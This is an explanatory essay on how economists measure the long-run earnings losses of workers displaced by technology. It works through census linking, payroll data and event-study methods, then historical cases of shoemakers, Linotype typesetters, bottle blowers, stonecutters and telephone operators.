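# What happened to workers displaced by past automation, and how AI may differ

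## How economists measure what a displaced worker loses

Technological displacement happens when an employer adopts a machine or program and no longer needs a person to do a task. This has happened repeatedly since industrialisation began. Machines took over most of the work of hand shoemakers, typesetters, telephone operators and dockworkers in turn, and robots and computers later took over many factory and clerical tasks. Total employment usually recovered after each wave, and economists often cite that recovery when asked how artificial intelligence will affect jobs.

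The recovery in the number of jobs doesn't show what happened to the people who held the old ones. That needs separate evidence, because a country can have as many jobs as before while those people earn less for the rest of their lives.

### Jobs and careers

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, not because of the worker's conduct. An incumbent is a person already working in an occupation when the new technology arrives. A later cohort is the people who enter the labour market after that and might otherwise have taken the old jobs. The same machine can affect these groups very differently. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) used a linked sample to study telephone operators and separate data to study the young women who came after them, and found different effects for the two groups.

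Successive census counts of an occupation do not show whether workers were dismissed or what happened to those who left. Suppose a town has 100 typesetters in one census and 40 in the next. Employers may have dismissed 60 people, or they may have dismissed nobody and left posts empty as older typesetters retired and younger ones moved away, which is called attrition. All 100 may even have left and been replaced by 40 new recruits. Those who left may have become foremen or janitors, or stopped working. Attrition also shifts the burden from incumbents, who may lose very little, to the later cohort, for whom a familiar way into work has closed.

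To find out what happened to workers, researchers have to observe the same people before and after the technology arrived. They have three main ways to do this, and each misses something different.

### Following the same people

For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the usual source is the census. Researchers look for the same person in successive censuses, ten years apart, by matching name, birth year and birthplace, which should not change. This can easily confuse two people who share a common name. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, a review of the field, reports that trained reviewers judged 15 to 37 percent of the links from widely used algorithms to be errors. It also found that no method, including hand-linking, consistently produces a representative sample. Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic, reporting in *Automated Linking of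 Historical Data* that a number of automated methods keep false matches under 5 percent.

The disagreement matters because a false link can create a false career change. A typesetter wrongly matched to a farmer of the same name, for example, seems to have left the trade. If such errors are equally common among workers in trades that mechanised and trades that did not, they mostly reduce the measured difference between the two groups, which makes the damage look smaller than it was.

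Women are harder to follow across censuses because most changed their surname when they married. Family historians have solved part of this problem by attaching census entries to the family trees they build online. Buckles, Haws and colleagues, in *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data*, trained an algorithm on such links and now match 58 to 79 percent of women between adjacent censuses, compared with 69 to 86 percent of men.

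Old censuses also lack data on pay. The American census first asked about income in April 1940, according to the Census Bureau's *Family and Individual Money Income in the United States*, and then only about money wages and salaries received in 1939. For earlier years, researchers use an occupation score, the typical pay of a person's occupation. The usual version is the median income in 1950 of everyone in that occupation, according to an answer to Hirschl's question, *Pre-1940 earnings data?*, on the forum of the census data project IPUMS. The score falls if a shoemaker became a labourer, but not if he remained a shoemaker at half the wage. Because censuses are ten years apart, a worker who was unemployed for four years and recovered before the next census appears to have lost nothing.

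From the 1970s on, researchers could use the records that employers file for taxes, social security and unemployment insurance, which give exact quarterly or annual earnings for very large numbers of people. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used quarterly earnings for a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986, and regarded them as virtually free of the errors people make when they report their own pay. But the files gave no personal details beyond sex and year of birth, and did not record schooling, occupation or hours. Without hours, the researchers could not separate a lower hourly wage from a shorter week.

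The more serious gap is that some workers disappear from the earnings records. Someone with no recorded earnings may be unemployed, retired, self-employed or working in another state. About a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in the Pennsylvania data again. Jacobson and colleagues dropped them to avoid overstating the losses, and calculated that keeping them would have made the estimates about 15 percentage points larger. Years later, Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, matched payroll records to a survey in which people reported whether they were looking for work. When they counted zero earnings only for people still looking, the estimated persistent losses roughly doubled. Studies that leave out people with long spells of no pay therefore probably understate the losses.

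Payroll records also don't include the reason a worker left, so researchers infer it from what happened to the employer. If a firm suddenly sheds a large part of its workforce (a mass layoff), most of the workers who left then presumably did not choose to. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, count a man as displaced if he had worked at least three years for a firm with 50 or more employees and left while the firm was shrinking by 30 to 99 percent over two years. The 99 percent ceiling excludes firms that appear to have closed only because a link between records broke.

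Flaaen and colleagues tested this inference. Only 55 percent of the people who left during a mass layoff told the survey that they left because of the employer's troubles. Others said they had quit for another job or gave some other reason. But a person who sees a layoff coming may well start looking early and truthfully report having quit. The researchers compared these departures with the normal rate at stable firms and estimated that the contraction caused about 85 percent of them. The layoff rule is therefore imprecise but good enough for most purposes.

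Surveys can instead ask people directly. The best-known American one is a supplement added to the monthly household survey every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines a displaced worker as an employee aged 20 or over who lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. The definition excludes self-employed people. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people who met this definition lost jobs they had held for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before.

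These figures are timely but easy to misread. Some of the 3.3 million had had three years to find work and others a few weeks. Jacobson and colleagues also point out that people report fewer job losses the longer ago they happened, and that they probably forget the mild ones first. Among people interviewed every four months, Flaaen and colleagues found that 55 percent of those who left in a mass layoff reported distress. An earlier study, which matched the three-year recall survey to California payrolls, never found more than 14 percent. The survey also doesn't measure what workers would have earned had they kept their old jobs, and the 49 percent who matched their old pay might have been earning a good deal more by 2026.

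### Expected minus actual

That last problem leads to the definition. An earnings loss is the gap between what a displaced worker earned and what the worker would have earned without the displacement. Over several years, researchers add up the gaps, and usually discount the later ones, since a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now:

loss = sum over years *s* of (expected earnings − actual earnings) ÷ (1 + *r*)^(*s* − 1)

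Here *s* is 1 in the year the job ends and *r* is the annual discount rate. Davis and von Wachter use a rate of 5 percent and add up 20 years of losses. Dividing the total by the worker's old annual pay gives the loss in years of pay, which lets economists compare a docker's loss in one decade with a machinist's in another.

Suppose a worker earning $50,000 could have expected to keep earning that much, but loses the job and earns 40, 30, 25, 20 and 15 percent less in the five years that follow, respectively.

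| Year | Expected | Actual | Gap | Gap discounted at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $14,286 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $37,500 | $12,500 | $11,338 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $8,638 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $42,500 | $7,500 | $6,170 |
| Total | $250,000 | $185,000 | $65,000 | $60,432 |

The loss is $65,000, or 1.3 years of pay, before discounting and about 1.2 years of pay after. By the fifth year this worker looks nearly recovered. If the remaining 15 percent gap never closes, the next 15 years add about $64,000 after discounting, which is more than the discounted loss from the first five years and brings the total to roughly 2.5 years of pay. Much of the disagreement about how badly displaced workers fare is about whether that gap closes.

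### Where "expected" comes from

Researchers cannot observe expected earnings, so they estimate them from a comparison group of similar workers whom the layoff or the machine did not affect. The simplest method subtracts the earnings gap between the two groups before displacement from the gap afterward. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvanians who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981. In 1974–79 these workers earned an average of $21,868 a year (in 1987 dollars), about $2,800 less than workers who kept their jobs throughout. In 1986 they earned $19,759, and the gap had grown to about $8,000. If the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, displacement was costing them about $5,200 a year.

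A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the loss at $2,108, less than half as much, because it leaves out the raises these workers would have had. People who kept their jobs were by then earning $3,095 more than in the 1970s. A study will also understate the loss if it treats the final year's pay as normal, because firms in trouble cut overtime and send people home for weeks at a time before they cut jobs. By 1981 the gap between the two groups had already widened by about $2,100, although the displaced workers did not leave until the end of that year.

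The event study extends this idea to many workers who lost jobs at different times. Researchers line people up by years since the job loss instead of by calendar year, so that a man displaced in 1982 is in the same position in 1985 as one displaced in 1981 was in 1984. Then they estimate something like

earnings of worker *i* in year *t* = aᵢ + gₜ + b·Xᵢₜ + Σₖ dₖ·Dₖᵢₜ + error

The term aᵢ is a constant for each person that captures permanent traits, such as schooling or talent. The term gₜ captures what happened to everyone's earnings that year, and X contains traits that change over time, mainly age. D is 1 if worker *i* in year *t* is *k* years past the job loss and 0 otherwise; it is always 0 for the comparison group. Each dₖ is the average effect on earnings *k* years after the job loss, and a negative dₖ is a loss. Davis and von Wachter estimate dₖ for every year from six years before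 the job loss to 20 years after it, relative to the two years before that period.

Economists use the years before the event to check the comparison group. The group is a believable stand-in if its earnings and those of displaced workers moved in parallel for a long time and diverged only around the job loss, but probably not if they were already diverging eight years earlier. The event can also be a factory's purchase of its first robot, in which case the sample can be everyone who worked there at the time, whether or not they left.

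### What can go wrong

Workers in declining trades may differ from other workers even before the decline. Ambitious people may have seen the machine coming and left, and employers who have to cut jobs may start with the workers they value least. The constant for each person accounts for differences in the level of pay but not in its growth. Displaced workers earned less on average before they lost their jobs, and low and high earners have had different raises over the past few decades, so Davis and von Wachter let the yearly changes vary with a worker's earlier pay. They also report a stricter check by von Wachter and two other colleagues, who compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. This removes the effect of the employer's choice of whom to dismiss. The estimates barely changed, which suggests that this kind of selection is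 a modest problem in layoff data. It is a greater concern in a trade that declines slowly over 20 years, because people have more time to sort themselves.

A comparison group may also be doing badly. Workers who kept their jobs at distressed Pennsylvania firms had losses about 20 percent as large as those of dismissed workers, so using them as the comparison group shrinks the estimated loss by a fifth. Comparing displaced workers with neighbours in a town where the main employer has just closed also understates the loss.

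Studies can also overstate the loss, and this error may be larger. Many compare displaced workers with people who never lost a job in the whole period, a group that was partly just lucky. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, tested this using a survey that interviews the same American families repeatedly. Displaced workers' earnings were still about 25 percent lower after ten years when compared with those of the never-displaced, but less than 5 percent lower when compared with those of people who kept their jobs in the year in question, whether or not they lost one later. Krolikowski's simulations show that the smaller figure is too small whenever one job loss makes another more likely, as it often does, and put the true average loss in these data at under 10 percent. Davis and von Wachter take a middle course, requiring the comparison group to stay in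 their jobs for three years. Long-run losses measured against workers who were never displaced are best read as upper estimates.

Finally, people lose jobs for reasons other than technology, such as recessions, imports and bad management. In the 2026 displacement survey, the most common reason for job loss among long-serving workers was that the employer had abolished their position or shift (44.4 percent), and the survey does not list machines as a possible reason. Mass-layoff studies therefore measure what workers lose after a layoff, whatever its cause, and they miss firms that automate and shrink by attrition without cutting 30 percent of their staff. To isolate the effect of a technology, researchers need to know when it reached a particular town, firm or trade. Payroll files and censuses seldom contain that date, so researchers have had to find it in company archives, customs declarations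 or, for the telephone exchanges, old local newspapers.

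## Shoemakers, typesetters and bottle blowers, 1850–1929

### English bootmakers

About 220,000 people in England made boots and shoes in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty. Most of them worked by hand, cutting the leather, stitching the upper and attaching the sole. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy boot leather, and workers using the new methods could make more than four times as much as those using the old ones. The newsletter Platypus Economics reports that in at least one bootmaking district thousands of workers struck for more than a year to stop the machines.

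Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, worked out what happened next from about 180 million census entries from 1851 to 1911. "Bootmaker" could mean an artisan who made whole boots or a factory hand who did one operation all day, so Vipond ran language-processing software over the original job descriptions to count the old crafts separately from machinists, riveters and other factory jobs.

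Over those sixty years 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Total employment barely changed and was about 213,000 in 1911. But every county in England lost artisan jobs, while nearly half of the new ones were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, a long way from village bootmakers in places like Devon.

Vipond followed individuals from one census to the next and found that machines rarely threw artisans out of work, at least among men. The number of artisans fell by about 150,000 mainly because young men stopped joining the trade. She attributes this to the slow spread of factories. Some demand for the old skills lasted for decades, and the men who already had those skills were enough to meet it. The harm fell on the later cohort, who had to look for a living elsewhere.

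This result depends on correctly linking records of the same person, a problem Vipond addressed in the final chapter of her thesis. British censuses recorded birthplaces in detail, which makes it much easier to tell apart two men with the same name, and the finding held up under a range of linking rules. Vipond's conclusion applies to men in particular, so the evidence is less reassuring about women.

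Like the American censuses of the time, these records have no data on earnings, so they cannot be used to calculate how many years of pay workers lost over their lifetimes. Competition from factories may have cut what the remaining artisans could charge for a pair of shoes.

That is roughly what happened to the hand-loom weavers, the best-known casualties of the Industrial Revolution. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that their number in the British cotton industry rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, because spinning mills had made yarn cheap and more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. For about two decades they earned much more than labourers. Power looms wove about 10 percent of cotton cloth in 1820 and 55 percent in 1832, yet the number of hand-loom weavers had fallen only 5 percent from its peak, to 227,000. A count of jobs would have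 shown almost no displacement, but weavers' earnings had collapsed in the 1820s as cloth became cheaper. By the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver. The number of weavers fell sharply only later, to 60,000 in 1845 and 10,000 in 1860. Power looms probably don't explain the whole fall in pay, which began soon after 1815, when they wove only about a twentieth of the cloth. Allen's figures also don't track individuals, so the weavers who were poor in 1840 may not be the ones who had been well off in 1810.

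### American shoemakers and the McKay stitcher

Shoemaking mechanised in the United States too, and Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, followed the hand shoemakers and their children through the change. The country had over 130,000 shoemakers in 1860. The next year factories began using the McKay stitcher, which let a less skilled worker sew soles 60 times faster than an artisan could. Gordon McKay, who owned the patent, licensed the machine only in counties he chose and charged a royalty on every shoe. In 1870 there were about 700 machines, all in 15 counties.

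Cockriel used this to measure the effect. Shoemakers in counties with good rail links to a McKay factory faced much more competition from cheap shoes than those in remote counties. Cockriel linked men across censuses, compared shoemakers with men in other occupations in the same county, and looked at how that difference varied with the county's exposure to McKay shoes. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit a whole county, such as a bad harvest. It also removes the effect of anything that hit shoemakers equally everywhere, so it misses any loss that all shoemakers shared.

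Within ten years, shoemakers in the most exposed tenth of counties were 23 percentage points more likely to have left the trade than those in the least exposed tenth. Cockriel describes this as a 52 percent increase, which implies that about 44 percent left even where exposure was lowest. Some of those departures probably come from records matched to the wrong person, but Americans also changed occupations often at the time. Shoemakers in exposed counties were more likely to end up in low-skill work. In the counties that had the machines, few moved away. Many took jobs in shoe factories, which paid less than the old craft, and they usually did not stay long.

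Exposed shoemakers also ended up poorer. The 1870 census recorded the value of people's property if it was worth more than $100, about four months of a shoemaker's wages. Exposed shoemakers were less likely to reach that threshold, and those who did had property worth 16 percent less, a difference equal to 1.3 years of wages.

No earnings records exist for these men, so Cockriel had to use a model to estimate their lifetime losses. A man who changes occupations gives up a skill he has spent years learning and starts again at the bottom of another trade, so if more men than usual leave a trade, it must have lost a good deal of its value. Cockriel estimated the cost of switching from wage data and from how often men switched, and used it to convert the extra departures into years of pay. The estimated loss was as much as 2.2 years of wages for shoemakers in the most exposed counties and 2.5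 years for their children. This estimate is weaker evidence than a wage record, but the property values come straight from the census and suggest a loss of similar size.

The children's losses are more surprising. In the 1850s, 29 percent of shoemakers' children who reported an occupation had become shoemakers by the end of the decade. In the 1860s, 15 percent had. The children in exposed counties did not move into other skilled trades. They were less likely to stay in school, and many were still in lower-paid occupations in 1880 and even 1900. Buyers of shoes gained, as did the new factory workers, who came from poorer and less literate families than earlier entrants to the trade. Cockriel puts the total loss to shoemakers and their children at $66 million, about the same as a rough estimate of what the machine saved in production costs.

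The two countries may have differed so much because the change was faster in America. In England the number of jobs in the industry stayed about level for sixty years, while American shoe employment fell by more than 35,000 in the first decade of the McKay stitcher. The two studies also measured different things. Vipond examined whether artisans lost their place in the trade, while Cockriel also had data on their property, so English artisans who kept their trade may have become poorer too.

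Moving might have helped the Americans. Bengtsson and Poignant (2023), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, followed Swedish ironworkers who lost their jobs as the industry modernised. They ended up in occupations that paid around 10 percent less than those of workers who had kept their jobs. They were also more likely to move to another part of the country, which seems to have reduced the damage.

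### Typesetters and the Linotype

Until the late 1880s a compositor set type much as printers had in the sixteenth century, picking metal letters one at a time out of a case. On the Linotype, an operator typed at a keyboard and the machine cast each line of text as a single piece of metal. *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (Barnett, 1926) reprints his 1904 study of the change, published when printers had only just finished adjusting to it. Manufacturers built 69 Linotypes in the United States and Canada in 1891 and 1,076 in 1895, and about 7,500 were in operation there at the start of 1904.

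Barnett first worked out how many hand compositors these machines could have replaced. An operator set at least 4,000 ems an hour (an em is a printer's unit for measuring type), and a hand compositor at most 1,000, so each machine did the work of four people:

- 7,500 machines × 4 hand compositors = 30,000
- × 1.5 operators per machine, since many machines ran two or three shifts = 45,000
- less 20 percent, since operators worked about eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked ten = 36,000

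This "potential displacement" is the number of people it would have taken to do the machines' work by hand. Far fewer lost their jobs, partly because the machines needed operators. By 1904 there were more than 10,000 operators, nearly all of them printers.

The best count comes from a union official's report for 15 New York offices in 1895. They had installed 293 Linotypes, and the number of printers had fallen from 1,512 to 968, a loss of 36 percent and fewer than two jobs per machine. Barnett thought that 300 to 400 printers were running these machines, at an average of 3,445 ems an hour. If they worked eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked ten, they did the work of roughly 830 to 1,100 people. Subtracting the operators leaves 530 to 700 surplus printers, and the actual fall of 544 was near the bottom of that range. So at this early stage, retraining and the shorter day probably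 explain most of the gap between potential and actual displacement, and extra printing probably explains little of it.

The printers' union, the International Typographical Union, was mostly responsible for the retraining. In 1889 it ruled that only "practical printers" could run typesetting machines in the offices it controlled. Local unions then negotiated "learners' scales" with employers, which let a printer work below the full rate for a limited period while he learned the keyboard. Some of the larger locals bought or rented machines for their members to practise on. In most places employers agreed to keep their existing staff as operators.

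The union protected these incumbents partly at the expense of the young. Apprentices learned the machine faster than older men did, and members wanted the displaced men to have the first chance at it. An 1894 rule allowed only formally indentured apprentices to work on it, and only in the last six weeks of their apprenticeship. Few printing apprentices were indentured by then. The union did not let ordinary apprentices do paid machine work until 1903, and then only in their last three months. Barnett thought that by 1903 the displaced printers had either found new jobs in the trade or left it.

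The operators did well. Of the 1,536 union wage scales for operators in January 1904, 68 percent set a week of 48 hours or less. Publishers put up little resistance to the shorter hours, because a newspaper needs most of its typesetters in the last hours before it goes to press, and machine composition was cheap enough that publishers could afford to have more of them on hand then. Operators earned about as much for an eight-hour day as hand compositors had earned for ten hours in 1891, or somewhat more. The work was also steadier, although operators agreed that it was much more tiring.

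Demand took longer to help printers. Early on, newspapers dropped the ready-made blocks of text they had used to save on typesetting, and editors became more willing to discard material already in type. But Barnett saw the big increase in demand after 1897, when competition made publishers pass on more of the savings. Newspapers added pages, the prices of books and commercial printing fell, and the extra work more than made up for the labour that the machines saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers which had bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers in 1900 as before. This was an opinion, not a count, and the printers employed in 1900 may not have been the same people.

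Mainly older men lost out. They couldn't work the keyboard fast enough, and because they had specialised in setting plain text, the work that the machine took over, they couldn't get other printing jobs either. Many became "substitutes", who filled in for printers with regular places. As more offices bought machines, more substitutes competed for days of work in the remaining hand offices. In several cities the union limited every member to five days a week to spread the work. Some men moved to small towns that had no Linotype yet, some started little cooperative newspapers, and others left printing. The New York offices had employed 396 substitutes before the machines came, apparently in addition to the 1,512 printers. The published return has no later figure for substitutes, so employment there may well have fallen by more than 36 percent.

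It is hard to say how many of these men would have been out of work anyway, because the worst years, 1894 to 1896, were also years of depression. A fifth of the members of the separate union of German printers were unemployed in October 1893, when manufacturers had built fewer than 1,200 Linotypes, so the machine was probably not the main cause. Barnett thought no safe estimate of unemployment among printers was possible. Nobody traced the men who left. American researchers began following up displaced workers only in the late 1920s, when Isador Lubin did so and Robert Myers studied clothing cutters in Chicago.

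### Bottle blowers and stonecutters

Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, told a federal commission that the printers had fared well because their union was strong, and other union leaders of the day agreed. Barnett disagreed, and his evidence is fairly strong. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone they liked, also hired printers to run their Linotypes. Employers in several cities tried unskilled workers and gave up. Women made up about 15 percent of American printers in 1900 but only 5 percent of machine operators in 1904, so publishers weren't using the machine to bring in cheaper labour.

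Barnett's explanation was that output on a Linotype depended directly on the operator's skill. A hand compositor could still use everything he knew except where each letter sat in the case, but he now had to use it faster. The union's rule gave its members a chance to show employers that they were worth their wages. Printers kept that advantage until newspapers began setting type by computer in the 1960s.

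Glass bottle blowers fared worse than the printers. Barnett gave them two chapters because the machines came in two stages. With a semi-automatic machine, a worker still gathered molten glass from the furnace and brought it to the mould, but the machine blew the bottle. The fully automatic machine that Michael Owens developed in Ohio in the early 1900s sucked up the glass itself and turned out finished bottles. It needed mechanics and attendants, and a blower's years of training were no use in either job. A rule like the printers' could at best have given blowers first claim on work that others could do for less. Barnett thought an employer would always be under great pressure to escape such a rule.

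Demand for the product mattered as well as skill. From about 1895, building contractors and quarries bought planers, machines that smoothed stone and cut mouldings. By about 1915, around 1,000 planers were working on American building stone, each doing as much as seven or eight men with hammer and chisel. Limestone that had cost $1.85 a cubic foot in Chicago in the late 1880s cost about $1.12 in 1913. Similar price cuts had created more work in newspapers, but builders could now use concrete and terra cotta instead of stone. They probably used less stone in 1915 than in 1900, even though it had become cheaper. Barnett estimated that planers and other new tools had pushed about half of the 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters out of the trade by 1915.

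He had to infer this from the output of the machines because the census counted stonecutters together with granite cutters and marble cutters. The combined total rose from 54,460 in 1900 to 85,737 in 1910, but census officials warned that the two figures were not comparable.

The stonecutters also fought the machine, which the printers had hardly done. In 1896 the Chicago union struck and won an agreement that planers would run only eight hours a day and that stonecutters would gradually replace the labourers who operated them. Two years later it demanded four hand cutters for every planer and, after a ten-week strike, got two. Then it refused to work in any yard that used planers. Every planer in Chicago stopped on June 1, 1899, and stayed idle until after a general strike in the building trades the next year. But the local unions could do little about the quarries, where most of the early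 planers were and workers had weak unions or none. In New York the union required five hand cutters for every planer from 1901. According to an authority Barnett consulted, the city and its vicinity had 2,100 stonecutters in 1900 and 1,000 in 1910.

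## Telephone operators, 1920–1940

The Linotype and the stone planer spread through their trades over a decade or more. Dial telephones also took decades to cross the United States, but in a small city they usually replaced most of the operators' work overnight. Because the census counted operators separately and local newspapers announced the date of the change, economists can compare women whose exchange switched to dial with women whose exchange did not.

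### The work and the cutover

A telephone exchange connected up to 10,000 subscribers. Each subscriber's line ran to a switchboard, where an operator took the number and plugged a cord into the right socket. A call to another exchange usually needed a second operator. The work got harder as an exchange grew, because each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one.

Telephone companies first hired men and boys as operators. A Boston company hired the first woman, Emma Nutt, in 1878, and other companies soon hired women too. According to the Richmond Fed, the companies considered women more polite, patient and reliable than men, as well as faster and cheaper. By 1920 women made up 95 percent of the telephone industry's 135,000 operators, and most were white, American-born and under 26. AT&T, which ran most of the network through its regional Bell companies, hired no Black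 operators until after 1940.

Former telephone operators remembered the job as desirable. It paid better than alternatives such as factory work and involved more contact with people, but connecting calls at speed for hours was exhausting. As many as 40 percent of operators left in a year, so far more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of such women born around 1900 did the work at some point.

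The first commercial automatic switchboard opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. *The Dial Telephone and Unemployment* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1932) explained how a small one worked. In an exchange with 100 lines, a caller who wanted number 63 dialled 6, and a metal shaft rose to the sixth row of contacts. Dialling 3 turned the shaft to the third contact in that row, which joined the two lines. Bigger exchanges needed more switches but worked the same way.

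AT&T began recommending automatic switching machines for large cities in 1917. The Bell companies had 32 percent of their telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but did not finish until 1978, partly because manual switching stayed economical in smaller places. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, during which the company had to get regulators' approval, install the equipment, hand out dial telephones and renumber its subscribers. In the last step, called the cutover, workers took a few minutes to cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connect them to the new machines. After that, operators handled only long-distance calls, requests for information, emergencies and any subscribers who still had manual service.

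The Bureau of Labor Statistics published yearly figures for one exchange that changed over between 1926 and 1927.

| | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | 1928 | 1930 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced operators | 214 | 244 | 186 | 157 | 120 |
| Operators in training | 74 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Maintenance and installation men | 13 | 13 | 29 | 19 | 25 |

Subscribers made 20 percent more calls in 1930 than in 1925, so the exchange would have needed about 345 operators under the old system. It had 124, or 64 percent fewer. The bureau compared 20 exchanges and companies in this way and concluded that full conversion normally removed about two-thirds of operators' jobs. The loss was larger where there were few long-distance calls. At one exchange, where another company handled most or all long-distance calls, the number of operators fell from 232 to 17.

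Like Barnett's "potential displacement" of printers, these figures measure how many workers the machines made unnecessary, which is different from how many lost their jobs. The number of operators at the Bell companies rose from 118,470 in 1921 to 161,669 in 1929 because Americans were making many more calls. It peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, according to *Telephone Operators*, a page on the engineering history site ETHW. So the occupation was growing nationally while city after city eliminated most of its local operators.

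### Transfers, temporary staff and a promise

High turnover let companies cut many jobs without dismissing many people. The exchange in the table had 74 trainees in 1925 and one in 1927, so it had evidently stopped recruiting, and it did not replace some of the women who resigned. Companies also moved operators to other exchanges. They needed extra staff to prepare for a cutover, but generally hired these women temporarily and could let them go afterwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics judged that the machines directly caused relatively little unemployment before 1929, while business was expanding and women who had to leave could usually find other work.

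Finding work for surplus operators became much harder in the depression. One exchange that switched to dial after the slump began had more surplus operators than resignations and openings elsewhere could absorb. The company kept many of them anyway, often part-time. In November 1931 an official of a telephone company that was planning a switch to dial publicly promised to keep all its regular operators. This was an early job guarantee, a commitment not to dismiss existing workers because of a new technology. The promise did not cover temporary staff, and the company warned that regular operators might have to work part-time.

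Other operators did lose their jobs. Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau, part of the Department of Labor, published a survey in 1933 of 78 displaced operators in two cities, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise. A year after losing their jobs, 18 of the women were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere:

- 10 in shops
- 8 in clerical jobs
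- 7 on private switchboards, such as those in hotels and large firms
- 4 in factories
- 4 in other jobs, including waitressing, nursing and beauty work

The other 27, about a third, were in neither group, and presumably most had no job. Many of the women had been unemployed for part of the year and earned less afterwards. The survey is small, and without a comparison group it cannot separate the effect of the dial from that of the depression. It also covered only displaced women, not any operators the companies had kept on throughout.

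### Ten years later

Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to operators in general. They took cutover dates from a 1937 AT&T list and from local newspapers, reviewing more than 26,000 pages. They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because companies normally converted a city of that size all at once. By 1940, 261 of those cities had converted.

Population was by far the best predictor of a city's switch to dial, so when the researchers studied whole cities, they allowed for different trends in larger and smaller ones. Much of the remaining variation in timing looks accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

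Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website with a shared family tree, to find the same women ten years later. They started with about 157,000 census entries for operators in 1920 and 1930. They found just over a third of these on the tree, and someone had attached the next census to about half of those, which left 27,473 women, or 17 percent. They gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to find, and a cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being in the sample. But women who never married and had no children probably have fewer relatives building family trees, and they were also more likely to make a career at the switchboard. The sample may therefore contain too few of the women who had most to lose.

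For about three-quarters of the operators they also found matched neighbours, 4.7 on average. These were women who had a job and lived in the same census district of roughly 1,000 people. They were within five years of the operator's age, and had the same race, marital status and family origins (American or foreign-born). They also matched on whether they had children. The researchers then estimated something like

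outcome ten years later = b₁·(operator × cutover) + b₂·operator + effects of city and year + personal traits + error

The coefficient b₂ is the difference between operators and other working women in cities that kept manual exchanges, and b₁ is how much that difference changed in cities that switched to dial. As in Cockriel's study of shoemakers, anything that affected everyone in a city equally drops out. In cities that kept manual exchanges, operators were 24 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be operators ten years later. In cities that switched, they were 16 points more likely. The estimated effect of the switch is therefore 8 points, which means that about a third of the women who would still have been operators no longer were.

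The next table shows the effect of a cutover on operators by their age at the first census. The estimates come from the researchers' strictest method, which compares each operator only with her own matched neighbours. They are in percentage points, except in the row for occupation scores. "ns" marks estimates that are not distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
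| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| In another telephone industry job | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 (ns) | +2.3 (ns) |
| Working at all | −3.6 | −2.8 (ns) | −3.2 (ns) | −7.5 |
| Occupation score, if working | −5.4% | −5.9% | −6.4% | −2.6% (ns) |
| In a lower-paid tenth of occupations than before, if working | +10.1 | +6.2 (ns) | +18.6 | +6.1 (ns) |

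Women over 25 lost the most work. Out of every 100 of these women, about 12 fewer were still operators at the next census and 7 or 8 fewer had any job, so more than half of those who lost their operator jobs had no paid work. Older printers had also fared worst when the Linotype arrived, and in both trades younger workers found it easier to start again.

Most of the younger operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, and the evidence that a cutover put them out of work altogether is weak. Those who were working had often moved to a lower-paid occupation (occupational downgrading). The estimate of 18.6 points for women aged 21 to 25 is probably too high, since a less strict comparison with all matched women in the same city gives 12.5.

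The occupation scores here are the median earnings of women in each occupation in 1940. In cities that kept manual exchanges, former operators who were working ended up in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than their neighbours' did. In cities with a cutover, the advantage was only 2 or 3 percent. On average, then, displaced operators who kept working lost most of the advantage that the job had given them, but did not fall below similar working women. In the text of their article, Feigenbaum and Gross describe a 5 percent fall in displaced operators' scores and an 8 percent rise in other operators' scores, which would put the two groups about 13 percent apart. But the gap is only 5 to 6 percent in their regression, which measures it directly.

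The smaller drop in occupation scores for women over 25 may also be misleading, because the scores leave out women who had stopped working, and they may have had the worst prospects.

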